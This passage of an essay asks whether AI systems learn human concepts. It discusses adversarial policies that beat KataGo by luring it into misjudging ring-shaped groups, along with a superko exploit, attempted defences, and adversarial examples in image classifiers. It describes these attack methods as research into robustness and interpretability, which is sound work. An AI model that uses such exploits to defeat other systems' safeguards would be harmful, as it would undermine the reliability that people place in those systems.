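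### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, which let its search predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. An early version exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

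The new adversary builds a group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo predicts a win with more than 99% confidence, and this confidence often collapses only one move before the ring is captured.

KataGo's strength depends on its visits, roughly the number of positions its search examines before each move. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

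| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

The adversary is a poor player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, shows one of the researchers, Tony Wang, beating it convincingly despite being a novice. The test was a little unfair because the adversary was predicting KataGo's moves rather than a beginner's, but other novices later beat it too. So novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. This pattern makes sense only if the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

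Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but both programs are superhuman, and an adversary that loses to novices should never beat them.

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and used its method without computer help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

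For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a head start of two stones. According to the Chinese news site Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin had five hours for the deciding game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and observers had thought even one win would be a success. The versions and time limits differed, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the best player in the world needed two extra stones to win by ordinary means, while an amateur who knew about the rings could still win after giving KataGo nine. David Wu, who developed KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

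### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu has proposed that the attacked network can overcount the liberties of large ring-shaped groups. The network was convolutional, which means that in each layer a point on the board receives information mainly from the points right next to it. The network therefore has to add up a group's liberties from stone to stone. For example, a count of three liberties to the east of one stone might pass to its western neighbour, where that stone's own liberties are added. This works for lines and branching shapes, but in a large ring the count can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again. A ring with four liberties might then register as having eight or twelve, and the network would predict that it wins a race against a group with six.

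A correct procedure has to keep track of which liberties it has already counted, and this takes up more of the network. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training does little to favor the correct procedure. Self-play does find human ideas that come up often. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls that the self-taught AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner sequences people play, then dropped some of them.

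There is some evidence that the ring causes the misjudgment. Wu found that the misjudgment disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the inner group remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The network's activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Adversarial training changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. None of this proves that the network counts liberties twice, and Wu put the chance that this account is broadly right at just over 70%.

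### Three attempts at a repair

Any Go teacher could explain the danger to a beginner, so one would expect a superhuman program to learn it from examples. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Prepared positions.** Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent.
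- **An arms race.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary.
- **A different network.** They trained a new program by self-play with a vision transformer, in which every point can draw directly on information from every other point.

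The first two defences worked well against the attacks used to train them. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table includes an earlier test by Wang and colleagues of the May 2023 version of KataGo.

| Defended program | Its visits per move | Win rate of a new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
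| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After the arms race, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After the arms race, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After the arms race, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo's results did not improve from one version to the next, although the two later versions had trained on rings more than twice as much as the first. The attackers had also trained for longer, so the rates don't measure the defence alone.

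The arms race is the best evidence of what KataGo learned. All nine adversaries used rings, but the rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences slight and can defend against all the variants about equally well. KataGo learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, then lost to the next variant. It seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring rather than rings in general.

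*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes an attack that exploits the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, rather than rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and plays as if it could take one back. Superko blocks the recapture, and the adversary revives a dead group. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits, even though one of the network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. It works less well than the ring attacks when KataGo searches more.

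### Is the architecture or the training to blame?

The vision transformer lost 78% of its games even though its information doesn't have to travel from stone to stone, so Wu's explanation appears incomplete. The transformer is weaker than KataGo, and *Adversarial policies in Go* puts it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. But it misjudged rings even on 11 by 11 boards. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and suspect self-play, since a program that plays only itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

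Self-play alone is unlikely to explain the weakness, because a convolutional network trained without self-play also had it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and the other with both convolutional and transformer layers. Each then played 720 games against the original adversary from openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70.44% of its games and the mixed network in 23.91%.

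The mixed network's improvement is real but smaller than it looks. Ju and colleagues also had both networks predict who would own the stones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Answering 0 for every stone, which favours neither player, would give an error of 1. The convolutional network's predictions were therefore confidently wrong, and the mixed network's were on average about as good as always answering 0. The researchers also didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, although new adversaries had defeated the other defences.

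The vulnerable programs were all trained on games in which large, endangered rings were rare. Architecture and self-play may make the problem worse, but training does little to correct errors in positions that rarely occur.

### Would more search or more training complete the concept?

More search helps the program find the capture by calculation when the network's judgment is wrong, but it takes much more computation. Going from 4,096 to 10 million visits multiplies the work by about 2,400, and it lowered the original adversary's win rate only from 97.3% to 72%. After the arms race, search worked much better against one adversary, whose win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

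The case for more training is stronger. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes little computing power, and that finding new attacks took 18 times as much. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap. They also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. The KataGo project's public training run has produced about 95 million games since late 2020, and in September 2026 the project reported that training was going well with new transformer models. The vision transformer result is a reason not to assume that these models judge rings correctly until someone tests them by training a new adversary.

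Even a successful repair would leave a problem for the convergence claim, because KataGo was superhuman for years without learning the general concept by itself, and its developers then had to supply the missing cases. They had already given it similar help with ladders, zigzag chases across the board whose outcome can depend on a single distant stone, by adding an input that marks which stones a ladder can capture. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, which novices learn early.

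A defender of the claim could answer that opponents who look for weaknesses are a normal part of the world, that self-play merely left them out, and that a learner under enough pressure from them would find the general concept. Nine rounds of the arms race did not produce that concept, though nine may be too few.

### What KataGo had and what it lacked

KataGo's network had most of the concept of life and death. It could not have beaten professionals without judging nearly all ordinary groups correctly, and its training directly rewarded it for predicting who would own each point at the end of the game. But it lacked the general form of the concept that people have, so superhuman strength on ordinary positions evidently does not require it.

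KataGo's errors are concentrated on one kind of group. It is nearly certain of its wrong judgments, and they often persist after millions of search visits. This weakens the objection that KataGo has the whole concept and merely miscounts, as someone who understands addition can get a long sum wrong. People's slips are scattered, and checking usually corrects them.

People have the general form of the concept partly because they learn it as a rule. Large rings are rare in human games too, but a person can go round a ring, count each adjacent empty point once and stop at the starting stone. KataGo's software also contains the rule of capture and applies it correctly to rings, both on the board and in its search. The weakness is in the network's forecast of which groups will survive, which it learned from examples.

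This matters for Wentworth's view that there is no continuum of concepts slightly different from "tree". If Wu is right, the network learned a slightly different version of the liberty count that agrees with the human one in more than 99.9% of games. The network's version is harder to state but simpler for a convolutional network to compute. How a learner computes may therefore affect which of two nearly identical concepts it learns, at least when its data rarely distinguish them.

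The case also shows a limit of linear probes. A probe for "alive" would probably score very well on positions from ordinary games without revealing the problem with rings. McGrath and colleagues tested their chess probes on positions from human games, so a high score there doesn't rule out a similar problem in unusual positions.

Unlike the faint patterns in photographs, the flaw is easy for people to understand once they see it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) calls the winning strategy straightforward, and Pelrine learned it from game records alone. The flaw was much harder to find. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for years to practice and analyze games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, the first to exploit the flaw was a program trained to do so.

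## Is a non-human cue the same as a non-human concept?

Two people can both know that it rained overnight, one from the wet road and the other from the noise on the roof. They used different cues, but they mean the same thing by rain. Defenders of the convergence claim can say the same of image classifiers. A classifier that relies on faint pixel patterns still recognises deer, so it may share people's concept of a deer and differ only in how it spots one. KataGo is a reason to be cautious about this argument. It matched people's judgments of which stones were alive in nearly every game, but it relied on a count that apparently fails on large rings.

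### The case for alien concepts

Ilyas and colleagues think that no explanation of such a classifier can be both faithful and meaningful to people, because a faithful explanation has to mention every feature the classifier uses, and some of these mean nothing to people. In their replies to critics, Engstrom and colleagues welcome another example of such features from the commenters Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, who showed that networks can learn to classify photographs from the finest detail alone.

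The argument works if an explanation has to describe the cue itself, but people often accept explanations that only name what a cue indicates. A Geiger counter responds to radiation that nobody can see or feel, and "it clicked because the rock is radioactive" is both faithful and clear. "It answered 'deer' because of a pattern that photographs of deer tend to contain" has the same form. However, a physicist also knows what else makes a Geiger counter click, while nobody knows what else contains the pattern. The explanation is therefore of limited use, because it doesn't help people foresee the classifier's mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues are partly right, though they overstate their case.

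Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the internals of image networks, expects alien concepts mainly in systems stronger than people. Evan Hubinger reports this conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) and warns that it is his own interpretation of Olah. On this view, the simplest models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Concepts become clearer as models approach human level. Olah had noticed, for instance, that InceptionV1 was more interpretable than the older and weaker AlexNet. Beyond human level, concepts are "still crisp but now quite alien". Hubinger suspects that this last drop in interpretability only reflects the limits of an unaided human, and that a more capable overseer might go on understanding stronger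 models.

The conjecture seems to fit both bodies of evidence, with image classifiers on the confused stretch and AlphaZero on the alien one, but it does so rather too easily, because one can assign any puzzling feature to either stretch after the fact. KataGo doesn't fit, because it is far stronger than people, yet its trouble was a blurred version of a human concept, which the conjecture would predict in weak systems. And if Cammarata is right that improvements to the architecture alone made the jumbled neurons in InceptionV1's last layer interpretable, the difference between InceptionV1 and AlexNet may also be due more to design than to capability.

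Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, holds the most pessimistic view. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of their disagreement about AI to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he thinks Yudkowsky rejects. He gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being basically right on this. In the extreme case Wentworth describes, a faithful translation of a human concept into the machine's terms would be too long to fit in the machine.

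Yudkowsky replied more mildly that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects less overlap with human concepts when a concept is tied to what the system can do, and least when it depends on the system's own inner workings, as "easy to understand" does. He puts human values in this last group. The evidence from images and chess doesn't fit this order very well. Deer belong to the natural world, yet classifiers recognise them by cues that people miss. AlphaZero's plans concern what a player can do, yet a grandmaster could explain some of them after seeing them. Neither line of research has tested concepts in the last group.

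Chan, Lang and Jenner criticise the natural abstraction programme on different grounds. They find it clear that abstractions are natural in some sense, but doubt that Wentworth's theorems support his main claims. The theorems concern information, not how a system stores it. For example, a scrambling function can be easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. Two learners could therefore share an abstraction in the theorems' sense and still be unable to translate between their versions of it. Wentworth fully accepted this criticism and said the problem had become his main work.

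### The case for shared concepts

Callum McDougall's survey, *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence*, concludes that adversarial examples do not significantly challenge the hypothesis. McDougall places them on the "confused abstractions" stretch of Olah's curve. His argument uses the two bell-shaped clouds of points that Ilyas and colleagues analysed. An ordinary classifier draws its boundary at an odd angle, very close to the centres of the clouds, so a small change can move a point across it. After adversarial training, the boundary is closer to perpendicular to the line between the two centres. McDougall regards the first boundary as a mistake about which dimensions distinguish the classes.

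But the first boundary is more accurate on ordinary data. It relies on a small measurement that is almost never wrong rather than a large one that is often wrong. Anyone who calls the classifier confused is assuming that the dimension people notice is the right one, which is the point in dispute.

McDougall's better argument is that people and networks learn from different data. People learned to see in a moving, three-dimensional world, where noticing a tiger's large orange shape is more useful than studying its fur. Most image classifiers are trained only on still pictures, where texture can be as useful as shape. If this explains the difference, networks trained on video should rely more on shape. Wentworth adds that convolutional networks have a built-in bias towards repeating patterns such as texture. But a preference for shape probably isn't enough to make networks represent images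 as people do, since Feather and colleagues found that training on scrambled textures didn't make networks' metamers more recognisable to people.

In the argument about data, McDougall also concedes Ilyas and colleagues' point that a network both robust and interpretable will require "explicitly encoding human priors into the training process", because more data of the same kind may not be enough. If engineers have to supply the human concepts, the network has not converged on them by itself.

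In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth explains why he expects learners to converge. Good performance alone doesn't produce natural abstractions, because a system could perform perfectly while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, with nothing but noise in between. He expects natural abstractions to come from some combination of pressure towards strategies that still work when the data change a little and pressure towards "broad peaks", which are solutions that still work when the system's own parameters change a little.

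Experiments on image classifiers have tried both pressures, although nobody designed them to test Wentworth's idea. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for broad peaks, left the shared fragile patterns as easy to manipulate as before. Adversarial training, which applies the first pressure, made those patterns harder to manipulate and made networks' metamers more recognisable to people, as Wentworth's account predicts. But further robustness did not reliably make networks more human-like, so the pressure seems to have most of its effect early and then level off.

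The interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentioned a finding that might also favour the hypothesis. Networks can memorise images of random pixels with random labels, but this takes longer than learning real photographs, perhaps because unnatural patterns are harder to find. By that standard, fragile patterns count as natural, because networks learn them readily and, in the original shifted-label experiment, relied on them more than on the visible cues.

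### Do stronger networks grow more alike?

Another defence starts from similarities between networks. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks become more capable. To compare two networks, they found each item's nearest neighbours in both and counted how many neighbours the two networks shared. Vision networks that solved more tasks were more similar to each other, and better language models were more similar to vision networks. Yet the highest agreement between language and vision was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was a lot or a little.

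Later work has supported part of the idea. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one model's representations of text into another's without any matched examples, which would be very hard if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways. Brbic's laboratory at EPFL found in 2026 that larger networks get higher similarity scores even when they have no more in common. After the laboratory corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but networks still tended to place the same items close together.

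This is convergence among machines, and the concepts they share need not be human. Networks of different designs also share fragile patterns, which could raise a similarity score just as shared human concepts would. The agreement also isn't independent of people, because people took the photographs and wrote the texts.

### The label as a natural latent

A toy example from Tsipras and colleagues can make the defenders' main reply precise. In it, one strong cue accompanies a thousand weak ones that an attacker can easily reverse. Two batches of 500 weak cues serve as the parts of the system, and the label is the candidate natural latent. To qualify, the batches must be independent given the label, and each batch must reveal the label.

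The first condition, mediation, holds exactly, because apart from the label each cue contains only its own noise. The second, redundancy, holds approximately. The chance that the average of a batch has the right sign is

500 cues: Φ(0.1 × √500) = Φ(2.24) ≈ 98.7%

250 cues: Φ(0.1 × √250) = Φ(1.58) ≈ 94.3%

Before seeing any cues, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the label. Seeing half of the cues reduces this to about 0.05 bits on average, and seeing a quarter reduces it to about 0.2 bits. The label is therefore roughly a natural latent, even though every cue that reveals it is non-robust.

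The same holds if one part is the strong cue, which stands for what people see, and the other is all the weak cues together. The two parts are independent given the label. The strong cue alone gives the correct label 95% of the time, and the weak cues together give it 99.9% of the time. A person who uses only the strong cue and a network that uses only the weak cues will therefore agree on about 95% of inputs, although they share no cues. So the defenders are right that a non-human cue can track a human concept on ordinary data.

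The classifier in this example is given the labels during training, but a learner could find the label without them. All the weak cues rise slightly when the label is +1 and fall slightly when it is −1, so their sum, suitably scaled, has eleven times the variance of any equally scaled combination unrelated to the label. A learner looking for the main pattern in the data would find this sum immediately. Finding the label would probably be harder in real photographs, because the background, the lighting and the animal's pose are likely to vary far more than the fragile patterns do. This may partly explain why networks trained without labels learned so little from those patterns in the tests by Li and colleagues.

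The result also depends on the choice of parts. If each weak cue is its own part, mediation still holds, but a single cue gives the right answer only 54% of the time and leaves 0.99 of the original bit of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell's strict condition, that every single part suffice, therefore fails badly. Chan and colleagues illustrate the general problem with two particles that are always either both to the left of a point or both to the right. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the two positions share information. But we can also describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these two quantities need not share any information.

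Wentworth replies that there is a strongly preferred way to divide the world into parts, because things interact with what is near them in space and time. For a photograph, this suggests using patches as the parts. Researchers could test a network that has learned only fragile patterns by covering the left half of each photograph and then the right. If the network still recognises deer both times, the patterns meet something like the redundancy condition in real pictures.

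### When the cues and the label come apart

Mediation and redundancy are properties of a probability distribution, and an attacker changes the distribution. If the attacker reverses the weak cues in every input, the label still satisfies both conditions. The batches are still independent given the label, and half of the cues still identify it 98.7% of the time when read in reverse. But the network learned to read the cues the old way, so its agreement with a person who follows the strong cue falls from 95% of inputs to about 5%.

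A natural latent can therefore survive a change that breaks a particular learner's method of finding it. This problem differs from the one Chan and colleagues identify with their scrambled message, where translating between two systems' versions of a concept is hard. In this case the translation is trivial, but the correct one has changed and the network has not adjusted to the change.

Now suppose the attacker tosses a coin for each input and attacks only on heads. The weak cues still all lean the same way, positive or negative, and that shared direction is their natural latent, but it now depends on the coin as well as the label. The label fails both conditions. Someone who knows the label can still learn something about the second batch from the first, because the first batch shows whether there was an attack, and the weak cues alone now reveal nothing about the label.

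On ordinary data, the lean and the label always match, so no test on ordinary data can show which one the network tracks. When the attack separates them, the network follows the lean. In this sense, the network had a different concept all along, which matched the human concept on all the data anyone had checked. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't exclude this, because the two learners make the same predictions only until someone intervenes.

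The intervention can also be accidental. If a new camera adds 0.1 to every weak cue, the average is still right for nearly all inputs labelled +1, but for those labelled −1 it now varies around zero and is right half the time. Accuracy falls from 99.9% to 75%, while the strong cue works as well as before. Mouton and colleagues saw a larger drop on their tissue slides after ordinary blur, noise and changes of contrast.

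A defender can answer that people rely on cues too. A hunter's wooden decoy fools people as well as ducks, and nobody concludes that those people lack the concept of a duck. Someone who picks up the decoy and finds that it is wooden stops calling it a duck, because they took its shape only as evidence that it was one. This suggests that a system with the concept, and not just the cue, should revise its judgment when its usual cue conflicts with several others that normally accompany the same thing.

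An ordinary classifier does badly by this standard. In a typical adversarial picture of a cat, the ears, tail and outline are all still those of a cat, but the classifier labels it "deer". KataGo is a mixed case, because its search sometimes corrects the network's misjudgment of a ring of stones, but often too late to save them. Adversarially trained networks do better, at least on images close to their training photographs, because they keep relying on the visible features when an image is changed slightly.

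### A chess concept that people have to be taught

In chess, AlphaZero's concepts may be new to people even on ordinary data. The grandmasters solved more of its puzzles after studying its answers. If they improved because they learned some of its concepts, the result could be read as convergence, since people were able to learn the concepts, or as divergence, since centuries of human chess had not produced them.

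Wentworth's example of snow favours the first reading. He expects people who have never seen snow to recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they arrive somewhere snowy, because they lacked only data. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, describes a similar case, in which one system has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. The second will never form the concept of blue, and the essay asks whether this counts against the hypothesis. If defenders can excuse every missing concept by pointing to a difference in data, the hypothesis predicts very little.

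The grandmasters were only partly like people who have never seen snow. They may have seen few positions like those in AlphaZero's games, but they had already studied the puzzle positions in the first test, and they improved only after seeing AlphaZero's answers. So for these concepts, that much time with the positions was not enough, and people had not independently arrived at the same concepts as AlphaZero.

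Wentworth could reply that AlphaZero may have found a natural abstraction that human players overlooked. According to AXRP, he considers his hypothesis compatible with people sometimes missing a natural boundary. The reply is reasonable, but it gives up some of the hypothesis's claim that natural abstractions are human-compatible. The more such cases there are, the less anyone can infer about a machine's concepts from a list of human ones.

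Successful teaching is also weak evidence that a concept is natural, because people can learn almost anything by rote, including irregular verbs and Morse code. The speed of learning is better evidence. Wentworth gives the example of a baby learning the word "apple". For an image of a million bits, finding the right rule by brute force would take about 2 to the power of a million labelled examples, but babies need only one or two. In a comment quoted by McDougall, Wentworth suggests a rough check for a natural abstraction, which is whether people can usually tell what someone means from a few examples, without a definition.

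The grandmaster study nearly applies this check, because each player saw only four examples of a concept and no definition. If four puzzles really were enough to teach the concepts on which scores rose, those concepts are more like "apple" than like the Morse code.

To apply the two conditions for a natural latent, we can treat the first and second sets of puzzles for a concept as the parts, and the concept as the latent. Redundancy requires that either set be enough to reveal the concept, and the players' improvement is some evidence of this. Mediation requires that the two sets have nothing else in common once the player knows the concept. This condition probably isn't met, because a player who had only learned to distrust the obvious move could have done better on both sets.

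Learning that failed to generalise would count against convergence. Suppose a player studied hundreds of puzzles that AlphaZero solves with one compact feature, and each puzzle helped only with positions almost identical to it. The player might eventually score well, but by memorising a long list of cases rather than learning the feature.
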